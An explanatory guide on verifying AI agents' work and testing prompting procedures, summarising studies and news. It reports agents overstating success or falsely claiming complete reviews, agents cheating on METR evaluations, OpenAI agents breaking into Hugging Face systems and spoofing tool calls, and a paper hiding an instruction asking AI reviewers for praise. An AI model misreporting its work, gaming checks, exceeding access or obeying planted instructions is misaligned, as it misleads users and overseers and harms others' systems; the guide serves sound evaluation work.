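With delegation, the number of misleading reports fell from 276 of 600 runs (46.0%) to 183 (30.5%), because far fewer reviews were incomplete. A user mostly cares about this total. The last row gives the share of incomplete reviews whose reports were misleading, which rose in the Claude models and was above 90% either way in the GPT models. The rise doesn't necessarily mean that delegation made the reports less honest, since the reviews that stayed incomplete despite the extra help may differ from the rest.

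These percentages do not show the rate for agents in general. The researchers chose large, nested collections partly because simpler ones did not reliably produce the behaviour, and they refined the scenarios mainly against Claude Opus models. It is also unclear what causes the behaviour. OpenAI attributed o3's false claims about its actions to graders that had rewarded attempts that looked successful, and says it responded by training on impossible tasks and rewarding honest admissions of failure. The three GPT-5.6 models came after that change, and 93.6% of their incomplete reviews in OverclaimBench were misleading.

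Transcripts also require caution, according to the study, because agents can fake tool calls in them. In July 2026, OpenAI agents that were supposed to work in isolation broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, while trying to game an evaluation. The evaluation organisation METR later found clear evidence of spoofed tool calls in at least 96 of roughly 1,300 transcripts, which the agents had expected the scorer to read.

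### Reports from real coding sessions

Outside a test, an agent's report covers much more than which files it opened. In *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) studied conversations between coding agents and software developers who were working on public projects and had agreed to log them. They took at most one report from each of 500 randomly chosen sessions, which gave 435 usable reports. One researcher compared the claims in each report with the preceding transcript, and a second verified the result. They counted a claim as unfaithful if the records contradicted it or if it went identifiably beyond what the records established. Of the 435 reports, 162 (37.24%) contained at least one unfaithful claim.

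To find out what kinds of false claim agents make, Yang and colleagues used a separate collection, in which a user had challenged a claim and the agent had then conceded. They classified 339 claims:

| Kind of claim | Share of 339 |
|---|---|
| Overstated success | 69.3% |
| Misreported observations, such as a wrong count | 13.3% |
| Faulty technical explanations | 12.4% |
| Evidence credited to the wrong object or version | 8.3% |

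(The shares add up to slightly more than 100% because some claims belong to two groups.)

Only 13 of the claims, 3.8%, misstated which actions the agent had taken or when. In most of the others, the agent had done real work but overstated what it had achieved. In one session, an agent merged some changes, passed 225 tests, pushed the result and reported "Done", but it had pushed to a different branch from the one the user was asking about, so the change never arrived. A compliance check would have found every one of those actions in the transcript. In another session, an agent tested a plugin by itself with a stand-in for the real program and assured the user that it would start normally, but it hung on the user's next attempt. Catching errors like these requires checking the final result as well as the steps.

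Reading transcripts by hand is slow, so the same researchers built a program called FaithDetector to do it. It uses GPT-6 Astra, with instructions based on the kinds of false claim in the table. It receives a report and the transcript up to that point, but nothing that happened afterwards, such as a complaint from the user. It picks out the checkable claims, compares each with the records, and returns a verdict with the evidence for it. For comparison, the researchers gave GPT-6 Astra the same material and simply asked whether it could find any unfaithful claims. The test covered 2,356 claims from 409 of the sampled reports, with the human labels as the standard:

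| | FaithDetector | Simple request |
|---|---|---|
| Share of unfaithful claims flagged (recall) | 87.0% | 59.7% |
| Share of flags that were correct (precision) | 90.9% | 78.8% |
| Macro-F1 | 93.1% | 80.4% |

F1 combines precision $P$ and recall $R$ as $2PR/(P+R)$, and macro-F1 averages the F1 scores for the faithful and unfaithful claims. The simple request missed two in five of the unfaithful claims, while FaithDetector missed about one in eight. Anyone who just asks a strong model to look for problems in a report should therefore not assume the report is faithful if the model finds none. FaithDetector also flagged some claims for doubtful reasons. For example, it flagged a claim that an installation command had created a particular file, because nobody had looked for the file afterwards. The human annotators accepted that the command normally creates it. Yang and colleagues acknowledge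 that their labels may share errors with the detector, and that the comparison doesn't show how much of the gain came from the list of claim types. They recommend FaithDetector as an aid to a human reviewer.

The gap between 37% and 80% doesn't show that agents are more honest in ordinary work. The 80.4% leaves out every run in which the agent touched all the files. Over all 1,140 runs in OverclaimBench, 54.6% of reports were misleading, and 35.9% contained an explicit false claim of completeness. That 35.9% is close to the other study's 37.24% only by coincidence. OverclaimBench covers one kind of claim, about how much the agent read, on tasks that make full reading laborious. The other study covers every checkable claim in a report, including explanations of how software works, on whatever tasks the developers set. It counts only what a report asserts, whereas OverclaimBench also counts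 a report as misleading if it fails to mention a gap in the reading.

The 69.3% also differs from the earlier figures, because it describes the mix of errors among claims already known to be bad. Developers notice that a fix doesn't work sooner than they notice that the model never opened a file, so claims of success are probably over-represented among the claims that users challenged.

### When the model tries and fails

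A model can miss a step or leave it incomplete without making a false report. Some procedures are too long for the model to carry through. Panda, Kadasi and colleagues (2026) tested this with arithmetic in *When LLMs Stop Following Steps*. Each prompt gave a model two numbers and a complete list of steps, such as "add the first two values" and "multiply the result by the second". The model had to work through the list without tools and return the final value. They tested 15 open models on 55,000 problems, with lists of 5 to 95 steps.

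The average share of correct first answers fell from 63% on 5-step lists to 20% on 95-step lists. Models almost never gave a wrong answer and then a right one in the same response. When a step could use values from up to seven steps earlier, average accuracy was about 24 points lower than when it used only the most recent ones.

Part of the decline came from responses with no readable answer, whose share rose by about 25 percentage points between the shortest and the longest lists. All 15 models were also more likely to show fewer steps than required on 95-step lists than on 5-step lists. For DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, the increase was 46 points. The program that counted steps looked for a particular written form, so it could miss steps that a model wrote differently. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b often gave its answer with no visible steps, and a compliance check can't establish whether such a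 model did the work in some other way.

These results come from one run per problem and don't include commercial frontier models, so the percentages say little about what the strongest systems can do. Some of the difficulty was also peculiar to the task. Accuracy was about 35 points lower on multiplication and division than on addition and subtraction, and repeated multiplication produced some enormous numbers. The general pattern, more steps and fewer correct results, needs no special explanation. If a model carries out each step correctly with probability $p$, if errors are independent, and if it never repairs one, then

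$$P(\text{all } n \text{ steps correct}) = p^n.$$

A model that gets each step right 99% of the time has a probability of $0.99^{100} \approx 0.37$ of getting 100 steps in a row right. A spot check of ten of those steps would most likely find no error.

The result depends heavily on these assumptions. If the model notices and repairs half of its errors, the effective accuracy per step becomes 99.5% and the result rises to about 61%. If errors cluster in a few runs, more runs are free of them. No single value of $p$ makes the formula fit the averages from the arithmetic study. An accuracy of 63% on five steps implies about 91% per step, which would leave almost no correct answers at 95 steps, but the models got 20% right at that length. One reason is that the averages mix strong models with weak ones and easy operations with hard ones, and the easier combinations of model and operation still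 succeed at step counts where the harder ones fail.

By the formula, a model that skips or repeats one delivery record in a thousand gets the total right on about 74% of 300-record lists. That would satisfy the employee's test for an improvement but not her standard for "overcome". To be right on 95% of such lists, the model could make only about one slip in 5,800 records. If the compliance log shows complete numbering with an occasional slip, she might try having the model count in blocks of fifty and a program add the subtotals. The same number of slips would harm the total just as much, but each would be easier to find and fix. If the numbering stops at record 60, the model isn't completing the procedure, and she should first check whether the output limit is cutting it off.

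### When compliance is perfect

A log with no gaps shows that the model followed the instructions, but it doesn't show that the instructions were any good, as with Vasileva's planning prompt. In the delegation experiment, perfect compliance established only that the two groups had worked differently. Separate counts of files read and defects found were needed to show that subagents helped.

A procedure can also be wrong in a way that makes the results worse when the model follows it carefully. Suppose drivers enter some deliveries by hand and leave out the reference code. A model that copies and numbers every code correctly will report too low a total for every file that contains such an entry, while a careless model might occasionally get the right total by luck. The compliance log would look normal, so the employee would find the fault only by comparing the totals with the true number of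 records.

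## Checking the result without relying on the model's word

The employee can check the result against the true number of records. This is a verifier, a check that doesn't depend on the model's account of its own work. The table lists the common kinds of verifier, roughly from strongest to weakest for judging whether a procedure worked.

| Verifier | What a pass establishes | What it can miss | When to use it |
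|---|---|---|---|
| Known answer | The result matches the answer on file | A wrong answer on file; a right answer reached some other way | The tester generated the task or has already solved it |
| Test program the model has not seen | The result behaves correctly on the inputs tested | Faults on other inputs | The result is code |
| Final state of a system | The required change happened and protected data is intact | Side effects that nobody listed | The agent acts on a website, a database or files |
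| Machine-checked proof | A formal statement follows from its definitions and axioms | A formal statement that differs from the intended one | The claim is mathematical |
| Expert review | A competent person found no fault | Errors in long or unclear work | No program can check the result |
| Another model as judge | A model found the result acceptable | Errors that look right | There are too many results to read, and people have labelled a sample |
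| The same model as judge | The model agrees with itself | Errors it would make again | Only to filter out obvious failures |

The order is approximate. A machine-checked proof gives more certainty than any test program, but only about a statement written in a formal language, and hardly any office work is written in one.

### Known answers and hidden tests

The delivery lists have known answers because a program generated them. Nobody knows the totals of the company's real files in advance, but the employee can get them by running a line-counting program, which the model can't do.

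This is about as good as a verifier gets, but ordinary bugs can still make it fail. The generating program might count a header line as a record, or the scoring program might be unable to read the model's replies, as happened in Xu and Chen's search for better settings. Before the trial, the employee should run the verifier on a few replies she knows are right and a few she knows are wrong, including some with odd formatting, and check every verdict. She also has to keep the answers away from the model, which researchers failed to do in some trials of self-correction.

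If the company lifts its ban on code and asks the model for a counting program, the employee can run each program on test files and compare the totals rather than the code, since two good programs may have no lines in common. She should keep the test files from the model, because a program written to pass tests the model has seen may work only on those tests.

Hidden tests cover only the inputs that somebody included. If a program gives a wrong total for a share $q$ of the company's files, and the employee draws $n$ test files at random, then

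$$P(\text{all } n \text{ tests pass}) = (1-q)^n.$$

A fault that affects one file in a hundred goes undetected in 50 such tests 61% of the time, and she would need about 300 tests to bring that down to 5%. She would do better to add awkward files on purpose, such as an empty one or one with a record that runs over two lines.

### The state of the system when the agent stops

An agent that returns a parcel or edits a database leaves a change in some system, and a verifier can read that system directly. Yin, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *Constructing Challenging Browser-Use Tasks by Controlled Environment Interventions*, measured how far an agent's own signal that it has finished can depart from what the system holds. Their September 2026 benchmark, BreakingWeb, has 519 tasks on seven websites that the researchers ran on their own servers. An agent attempts each task twice with the same instruction,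 once on the normal website and once after the researchers have changed something. They made changes at four levels:

- The content of the site before the agent starts, such as a phishing email in an inbox or decoy records.
- The data on the server, such as scrambled timestamps.
- The network traffic, such as temporary errors, out-of-date data, or a forged message that a change has succeeded.
- The page in the browser, such as a button that ignores a click or a label beside the wrong field.

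The design rules required that an agent could detect each change and that a competent user could work around it with a few extra actions.

A program scores each run from the data stored on the server. It has one list of changes the agent must make and another of data the agent must leave alone. If the task is to mark five unread invoice emails as read, the agent fails if it marks only four, or if it marks all five plus an unrelated message. The agent's claims and the messages on the page don't affect the score.

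The main results come from six agents that read web pages as text. A run ended when the agent declared it finished, reached 40 actions or ran out of time, or when the software broke down.

| Model | Passed, normal site | Passed, changed site | Failed, among changed-site runs declared finished |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 72.1% | 44.5% | 54% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 63.2% | 42.6% | 57% |
| GPT-5.4 | 61.3% | 35.1% | 65% |
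| Claude Opus 4.7 | 54.5% | 31.6% | 55% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 50.3% | 28.1% | 58% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 33.1% | 15.2% | 85% |

The Gemini and GPT agents declared 99 to 100% of their runs on the changed sites finished, so their declarations gave almost no information about whether a run had succeeded. GPT-5.4 failed 64.9% of all its runs on those sites and 65% of the ones it declared finished. The two Claude agents declared only about 65% of their runs finished, and their declarations were slightly informative. Claude Opus 4.7 failed 68.4% of all its runs on the changed sites but 55% of the ones it declared finished, so a user who relied on its declaration would still have been wrong more often than right.

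An agent can stop and admit that something is missing, so declaring a run finished does not always mean claiming success. Yin and colleagues searched the agents' final reasoning for words such as "saved" or "submitted", but that search could also match "not saved". They report that in 75% of the six agents' failures, the agent declared the run finished although a required change was missing. That figure excludes failures that fitted none of their categories, most of which ended without a declaration. Including them lowers the share to about two-thirds.

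Forged success messages were the most damaging of the common changes. They appeared in 504 of the six agents' runs, and 70% of those runs failed. In one task, an agent had to return an item to an online shop. Gemini 3.1 Pro submitted the return, received a forged confirmation and declared the run finished at its fifth step without checking the order's status. The return had not gone through, although the model passed the same task on the normal site. The failure could be seen only in the order itself. A compliance check would have missed it because the transcript contains a real form submission and a real tool result reporting success.

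People coped better with the changes, which lowered their pass rate on 140 of the tasks from 76.4% to 66.4% on a first attempt, and from 80.7% to 75.0% when they repeated the task straight afterwards. None of these rates measures how often agents fail on ordinary websites, which are not designed to trip them up. The researchers suggest that agents should reread the relevant page before declaring a run finished, but did not test this. If a model proposed this procedure, BreakingWeb would be a good place to test it, because the score doesn't depend on whether the agent reread the page.

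#### A smaller version

A smaller test can apply the same principle. One developer gave four browser tasks to two models, Mistral Small and gpt-oss-120b, and ran each combination twenty times, for a total of 160 runs. The developer set a success condition for each task beforehand and never showed it to the agent. For a login, the page afterwards had to contain a "Logout" link. When the agent stopped, a program checked the condition and recorded the agent's claim separately.

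In 91 of the 160 runs, the agent reported success although the page did not meet the condition. No agent reported failure, although five runs hit the step limit before the agent reported anything. Both models passed every run of the login task and failed nearly every run of two other tasks. On the fourth task, which involved deleting items, Mistral Small wrongly reported success 12 times and gpt-oss-120b twice.

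This is weak evidence about agents in general, since one person designed, ran and scored everything and nobody else has repeated it. Mistral Small did admit failure in 18 of 20 runs when the developer cut off the session halfway through a login.

In a separate set of runs, the developer's software accidentally put a description of an obstacle into the agent's prompt, and for a few hours three conditions seemed to have eliminated false reports. Anyone who relies on a hidden condition should read the exact text that the model received. The timing of the check also matters. In other login runs, Llama 3.3 70B logged in, clicked the "Logout" link, and then reported a successful login. A program that tested the page one step earlier would have passed those runs.

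### Passing the check without doing the task

A verifier tests a proxy for what the user wants, and a result can pass the test without meeting the user's actual need. Suppose the company's export program writes a record count, such as "312 records", at the top of every file. A model that copies this number gets every total right without counting. The company may be happy with that, but the trial doesn't show whether numbering helps, and the totals may be wrong again if a file lacks the header.

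OpenAI staff made a similar mistake in public in October 2025. According to The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened*, an OpenAI manager wrote that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten unsolved problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. GPT-5 had actually found them in existing research. Thomas Bloom, who owns the website that listed the problems as "open", used the word to mean only that he did not know of a solution. Checking that each solution was correct would not have exposed the error, because the false claim was about how GPT-5 had obtained them.

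It is worse when the model gets round the check itself. METR (2026) tried to measure the 50% time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June. This is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person needs for it, at which a model succeeds half the time. METR defines cheating as exploiting faults in the test environment or using methods that a task forbids, and it detected more of it than in any public model it had tested with the same agent software. The result depended on what METR did with those runs:

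| Runs with detected cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Counted as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discarded | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Counted as successes | Over 270 hours | Not reported |

The largest estimate is about 24 times the smallest, though all three come from the same runs of the same model. METR does not regard any of them as a robust measurement. Its standard method is to count cheating as failure. This makes sense for someone who needs the work done properly, but it may understate what the model could do by legitimate means. Discarding the cheating runs left METR with no data for several of the long tasks that would have been most informative. Counting them as successes gives the number a tester would have got by trusting the verifier and never looking for cheating.

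The company should decide before the trial how to treat a run in which the model gets around the check. Counting it as a failure is the sensible default, and the report should give the number of such runs in each arm. METR notes that the wording of prompts and task instructions can affect how often a model cheats. A procedure changes the prompt, so it could also change how often the model cheats, and the tester might then mistake a rise in undetected cheating for a rise in ability.

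### Machine-checked proofs and expert review

Mathematicians can have a computer check a proof if someone writes it in a formal language such as Lean. The computer confirms that each step follows from the axioms, the definitions and the earlier steps, so nobody has to trust whoever wrote the proof. In August 2026, OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* presented ten results from an internal version of its model Astra. The model itself wrote the Lean version of every argument, which doesn't weaken the check because Lean performs it.

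Lean cannot check whether the formal statement means what the author says it means. A valid proof that a total equals the number of reference codes would not help the employee if some records have no code. A person has to compare the formal statement with the claim as stated in ordinary language.

OpenAI's claimed solution of a case of the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, shows why this comparison matters. The company released the solution with a Lean proof in September 2026. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that a team led by Anders Hansen at the University of Cambridge later found that the Lean proof did not match the written paper. Hansen thinks the Lean code does contain a solution, so the mismatch probably does not invalidate the claim. OpenAI says its models may have produced two different proofs.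 Even so, it would have been a mistake to treat the Lean proof as confirmation of the paper's argument.

On 6 October, OpenAI published 722 more manuscripts on 372 problems. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reports that about 42% of the main results had a Lean proof, and that OpenAI acknowledged some of the others could contain errors. The company withdrew three manuscripts the next day. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) explains that a sign error invalidated an argument in one of them and broke a construction that the other two relied on. OpenAI also revised 14 others. Fakti's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* says OpenAI's internal audit found the sign error, whereas Infobae credits outside experts.

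If a result has no formal proof, an expert has to read it and check it. OpenAI itself wrote in February, in *Our First Proof submissions* (2026), that the correctness of research-level proofs is hard to establish without expert review. But experts are few and slow, and they can't check a proof they don't understand. According to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026), Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London looked at thirty manuscripts in his field. He found seven of them relevant, and only one had a Lean proof. In Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026), a mathematician describes a senior colleague who tried to read the paper on one of his favourite problems and found it unintelligible.

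Experts can also disagree about what a correct proof proves. In October OpenAI announced that its model had proved the existence of Yang–Mills theory, part of the mathematics behind particle physics. A committee of five physicists examined the 1,147-page manuscript before its release. A critic argues in *The Shepherds Release the Flock* that the published assessments mainly check whether the Lean code agrees with the claims in prose. He says OpenAI is wrong to describe one part as a completion of the Standard Model of particle physics, because the construction lacks an essential ingredient of that model. If he is right, checking the proof with Lean could not have revealed the problem.

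None of this verification shows how often the model succeeds. International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* reports that OpenAI posed roughly 4,000 problems to the model and published the results it judged significant. Even if every manuscript were correct, a reader would still need the failures to work out a success rate. Similarly, an employee who checks only the totals that look plausible can't tell how often the model is right.

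### Models as judges

Some results have no answer key and are too numerous for people to read. A tester who wants to know whether a procedure improves five thousand customer emails will probably ask another language model to grade them. The grades arrive quickly, usually with a fluent explanation, but the explanation is no more evidence that the grades are right than a fluent description of a procedure is evidence that it works. In the Information Age article, for example, the writer asked GPT-5.6 Sol about one of OpenAI's prominent new results and got the verdict "a serious hallucination". The verdict might be correct, but without an independent check of the proof, a reader can't tell whether the error is in the proof or in the model's verdict.

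A judge reads everything in the result, including any text addressed to the judge. Some researchers have tried to exploit this in scientific papers. Retraction Watch's *‘Give this paper a good review’* describes a paper, since retracted by its publisher, with a hidden instruction asking any language model that reviewed it for a favourable verdict. The episode doesn't show that any model obeyed, but a tester can at least remove everything from a result that isn't part of the answer, including the tested model's assurances that it checked its work.

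#### Calibrating a judge

Before anyone relies on a judge, people should grade a sample of the same results and compare. The overall agreement rate is a poor summary. If 90% of the results are right, a judge that accepts everything agrees with the human graders 90% of the time. Two separate rates are more useful: the share $s$ of right results that the judge accepts, and the share $f$ of wrong results that it accepts. If the true pass rate is $p$, the judge will accept a share

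$$a = s\,p + f\,(1-p), \qquad\text{so}\qquad p = \frac{a-f}{s-f}.$$

Suppose the employee had no answer key and used a judge that accepts 95% of correct totals and 20% of wrong ones. If numbering raises the true pass rate from 40% to 70%, the judge's acceptance rate rises from 50% to 72.5%. The real gain of 30 points appears as 22.5 points, but the formula recovers the true rates from the acceptance rates.

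The correction works only if the judge makes errors at the same rates in both arms. That is doubtful if the procedure changes how an answer looks. Three hundred numbered lines may persuade a judge that the total is right. Suppose the judge accepts 95% of right totals in both arms, but accepts 20% of wrong totals without numbering and 50% with it. If both arms are right 40% of the time, the judge accepts 50% of the plain answers and 68% of the numbered ones, so numbering appears to add 18 points when it has no effect on accuracy.

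The employee should therefore estimate both rates separately for each arm. The human graders should not see the judge's verdicts or, as far as the format allows, know which arm an answer came from. If she adjusts the judge's instructions to match the human grades, she needs a fresh sample to measure the rates and must not change the judge's version or instructions afterwards. Small samples give only rough estimates. If the judge accepts 10 of 50 wrong answers, its true acceptance rate for wrong answers could plausibly be anywhere from about 11% to 33%.

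#### The same model

The same model is last on the list mainly because models tend to repeat their mistakes, as Vasileva found, so a model judging its own answer may well repeat the mistake in its verdict. It could also favour an answer because the phrasing is its own. A tester can check for this by mixing in answers from a different model and measuring $f$ for each source. The judge is biased if it accepts wrong answers from its own model more readily than equally wrong answers from the other.

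A model can still usefully reject its own obvious failures, such as a reply that contains no total, but its approval is much less reliable. In the invented run with 287 records, the model skipped one and numbered the rest up to 286. If asked whether 286 is right, it can find that number on its last line and say yes.

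## Choosing what to compare the procedure with

The employee now has a verifier she trusts. Testing the numbering instruction only on lists that the model got wrong tends to exaggerate the gain, because some of those lists would have come out right on a second attempt anyway. This would be the quickest test, since she would only have to rerun those lists with the instruction and count how many come out right. A user who complains about a total and then gets a correct one is making the same comparison informally.

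### The second-attempt effect

Suppose a model has a 40% chance of passing each of 100 tasks. On average, it will fail 60. If the tester repeats those 60 without changing anything, the model will pass about 40% of them, or 24. A tester who had added a procedure before the second attempt would credit the procedure with fixing those 24 failures.

The mistake is to repeat only the failures. If the tester also repeated the 40 successes, about 24 of them would fail and 16 would pass again. Those 16, plus the 24 passes from the repeated failures, would give the second round about 40 passes, the same as the first.

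The effect is smaller when tasks differ in difficulty. If task $i$ has a pass probability of $p_i$, the expected number of repairs from an unchanged second attempt is

$$\sum_i p_i(1-p_i).$$

If a model's average pass rate on 100 tasks is 40%, repeating the failures unchanged is expected to repair at most 24 of them, and it reaches 24 only when all the tasks are equally hard. If the model passes half the tasks 80% of the time and never passes the other half, the average is still 40%, but the expected number of repairs is only 8. Models tend to repeat their mistakes, so the real number will usually be below 24, but the tester can't know what it is without running the tasks again unchanged.

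In a conversation, the second attempt also benefits from the complaint, which rules out the first total as an answer. A gain after a complaint could therefore come from the new method, chance, or the complaint itself.

### The arms

To separate these explanations, a tester runs the same tasks under several conditions, called arms. Each arm other than the procedure itself tests a rival explanation of the gain:

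| Arm | For the delivery records | Rival explanation | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | The question alone | The model would have done as well anyway | 200 short answers |
| Equal-budget | The question alone, asked several times, with the most common total as the answer | More attempts or more text would have helped as much | About as much computing as the procedure |
| Placebo | The model copies each reference code onto a new line, but writes "record" in front of it instead of a number | Any instruction of this form would have helped | As much text as the procedure, plus the work of writing and checking the placebo |
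| Expert-written procedure | A colleague's instructions for counting long lists | Any sensible instructions would have done as well as the model's | An expert's time, plus another 200 runs |
| One step removed | The model writes a number for each record but doesn't copy the codes | The missing step contributes nothing | Another 200 runs for each step tested |

The equal-budget arm can change the picture a great deal. Suppose the model has a 40% chance of getting each list right, and the employee asks five times and takes the most common total. If the attempts are independent and no two wrong totals agree, the right total appears at least twice, and so wins, with probability

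$$1 - 0.6^5 - 5 \times 0.4 \times 0.6^4 \approx 0.66.$$

That is close to the 70% she hopes to get from numbering. Voting would probably gain less in practice, because real attempts share mistakes. She would need to run this arm to know how much less. Researchers who re-examined self-correction methods in 2023 attributed part of the published gains to extra attempts.

She has to decide what "equal" means, because two procedures can match in attempts, generated tokens, tokens read, waiting time or money and still differ in the others. Five bare totals take far fewer generated tokens than 300 numbered lines, but the model has to read the list five times. It makes sense to match whatever limits her in practice. She also needs a rule for choosing among the attempts that she could use on the company's real files. Counting a list as solved whenever any of the five totals is right requires the answer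 key, which no one has for a new file. Choosing is easier for programmers, who can often run each attempt against tests and keep one that passes.

A placebo should keep everything except the ingredient that supposedly makes the difference. The model claimed that numbering solves the problem, so the employee's placebo keeps the copying and replaces the numbers. With such a short procedure, a placebo is almost the same as removing a step. With a twelve-step skill file, the two can differ more. The placebo might be an equally long skill for an unrelated job, while other arms could each leave out one check.

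The expert-written procedure is most informative when the model's own procedure fails. If the expert's instructions help, the model can improve at the task but wrote itself poor instructions. If they don't help either, instructions may be the wrong remedy. SkillsBench, a test of instruction files for agents, compared files written by people with files written by the model and with no file at all.

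### What each pattern of results means

| Result | Conclusion |
|---|---|
| The procedure does worse than the baseline | It does harm |
| It does no better than the baseline | There is no evidence that it helps |
| It beats the baseline but not the equal-budget arm | Extra attempts or text could explain the gain |
| It beats the baseline and the equal-budget arm, but not the placebo | The package helps, but there is no evidence that its content matters |
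| It beats the baseline, the equal-budget arm and the placebo | The content contributed to the gain |
| It beats the placebo but not the baseline | The placebo probably did harm, and the procedure has no demonstrated benefit |
| It beats the baseline, but the expert's version does better still | The procedure helps, but people can write a better one |
| Removing a step makes no difference | There is no evidence that the step is needed |

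In this table, one arm "beats" another if it wins by at least the margin the tester wrote down in advance. The employee chose 15 points over the baseline, and she needs to choose margins for the other comparisons too. When one arm fails to beat another, the two may still differ, since a small trial can easily miss a real difference.

### Keeping everything else the same

These conclusions hold only if the arms are identical except for the thing being tested. Every arm should use the lists, model version and settings specified in the employee's written prediction. If the numbering arm got shorter lists, it would look better for that reason alone.

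Preet, Lin and Patel (2026), in *ReasonLab*, give a clear example of what can go wrong. They tested eight ways of prompting on ten sets of multiple-choice questions. They ran all eight on 12 model configurations (a model with a particular reasoning setting), but ran the direct prompt, which asks only for the answer, on 15 others as well. Many of those were strong commercial models. The table compares the direct prompt with a method called Self-Analogical, in which the model first makes up similar questions and works through them:

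| Average accuracy | Direct prompt | Self-Analogical |
|---|---|---|
| Every combination of model and question set on which each ran | 60.8% | 58.8% |
| Matched combinations, no reasoning requested | 48.3% | 53.0% |
| Matched combinations, reasoning enabled | 70.8% | 70.5% |

The 58.8% is the average of the two matched figures below it, weighted by the number of combinations. On the same models and questions, with no reasoning requested, Self-Analogical scored 4.69 points higher than the direct prompt. Its raw average is two points lower only because the direct prompt also ran on stronger models.

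Four other prompts that asked the model to reason or plan also helped, by 3.92 to 4.61 points, when the model wasn't otherwise asked to reason. The differences among the five prompts were too small to separate from chance, and none of the five helped when reasoning was already enabled. The matched comparison doesn't show why they helped without it, because the direct prompt asked for only the answer letter, while the others let the model write at length first. Repeating the question, which lengthens the prompt but not the answer, didn't help.

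The scoring rule also has to be the same for every arm, but even a shared rule can favour one arm. Preet and colleagues had a program read the last answer in the required format from each response. Self-Analogical responses often contained several such answers, because the model had worked through its own examples first. Reading the first answer instead of the last would have changed that method's accuracy by more than 30 points, but no other method's by more than 0.2. The employee faces the same risk, because a program that takes the first number in a response as the total would read "1" from every numbered list.

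#### Random order and blind scoring

If the employee ran all the baseline lists on Monday and all the numbering lists on Tuesday, an overnight change at the provider would look like an effect of numbering. She can avoid this by putting every combination of list and arm into one file and having a program shuffle it before the first run. A disturbance halfway through would then affect all the arms about equally.

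People who score results should not know which arm a result came from, because they may read an ambiguous answer more generously if they expect the procedure to work. This is easy for delivery totals, because a program compares them. It is harder if the procedure is meant to improve the style of customer emails, because a scorer has to read the whole email and may guess which arm produced it. The tester can then ask scorers to guess the arm and report how often they were right.

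### A dictionary that helped whatever it contained

A procedure sometimes introduces a second change. In *Right Tool, Right Job* (September 2026), Wasserman and Beauchemin trained a small model on French text and then tested it in English. The tests were BoolQ, which has yes-or-no questions about a passage, and RTE and MNLI, in which the model judges whether one statement follows from another. Scores rose by 5 to 9 points when the researchers put a block of French–English word pairs in front of each item, so the model seemed to be using the pairs as a dictionary.

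However, the runs with word pairs had also used a French template for the answer, while the runs without them had used an English one. The researchers repeated the comparison with the French template throughout and added two kinds of placebo:

| Text before each item | BoolQ | RTE | MNLI | Average gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45.2% | 54.0% | 32.2% | |
| Relevant word pairs | 49.2% | 54.0% | 35.2% | +2.33 points |
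| The same number of unrelated word pairs | 50.0% | 54.0% | 35.2% | +2.60 points |
| English words paired with themselves | 48.2% | 54.0% | 34.0% | +1.60 points |

More than half of the apparent gain disappeared when the researchers held the template constant. The rest did not depend on the words being relevant, and even pairs with no translation produced most of it. A baseline with the right template would have revealed the template's effect, but without the placebos the researchers could still have attributed a plausible gain of 2.33 points to vocabulary.

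The trial can't show that a block of irrelevant text generally adds two points. It used one model with 125 million parameters (weights), tiny by current standards, and the researchers had not planned the comparison in advance. On a related test, two models they trained with nominally the same recipe, but with the sentences in a different order, differed by 4.9 points. Another copy of the model might therefore show no gain from any of the blocks. That possibility doesn't support the dictionary explanation, which requires relevant words to do better than unrelated ones.

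The same noise makes it hard to tell which of several changes caused an effect. Wasserman and Beauchemin had changed several parts of the model's training at once, and its score on that related test had fallen from 51.0% to 43.3%. They then trained new versions with one change each. Only a different tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens, gave a similarly low score (43.5%), so they blamed the tokenizer. But the new version with none of the changes scored 46.1%, and that 2.6-point difference is smaller than the 4.9 points that reordering the sentences could produce. The tokenizer may well be responsible, but these scores are weak evidence for it. An employee who removes one step from a procedure and sees a small drop should be equally cautious about crediting that step.

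### Error reports that did no better than a placebo

The content of feedback ought to matter in code repair, since a report of what went wrong tells the model what to fix. İşcan (2026), in *Form, Not Content?*, tested this in July 2026 with small code-writing models, and registered the decision rules beforehand. The main trial used a 1.5-billion-parameter model and 40 programming tasks on which earlier attempts had failed. In each arm, the model got four attempts per task, and a task counted as solved if at least one passed the public tests.

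| Arm | Information in the prompt | Tasks solved, out of 40 |
|---|---|---|
| Procedure | Real information about the errors | 10 |
| Placebo | A block with the same layout but no error information | 12 |
| Mismatched errors | Error information from a different task | 8 |
| Baseline | No intervention | 7 |

A conventional trial would have compared 10 with 7 and perhaps reported that error information helps. İşcan required the procedure to pass two gates. To pass the "signal gate", it had to solve at least three more tasks than the baseline. To pass the "content gate", it had to solve at least five more than the placebo and five more than the arm with mismatched errors. If a procedure passed only the first gate, İşcan would attribute the improvement to its form rather than its content.

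The procedure narrowly passed the signal gate, solving three more tasks than the baseline. It failed the content gate, solving two fewer tasks than the placebo and only two more than the mismatched errors. The procedure and the placebo had the same outcome on 34 of the 40 tasks. Of the other six, the procedure alone solved two and the placebo alone solved four. That split could easily arise by chance, so it isn't evidence that the empty block was better.

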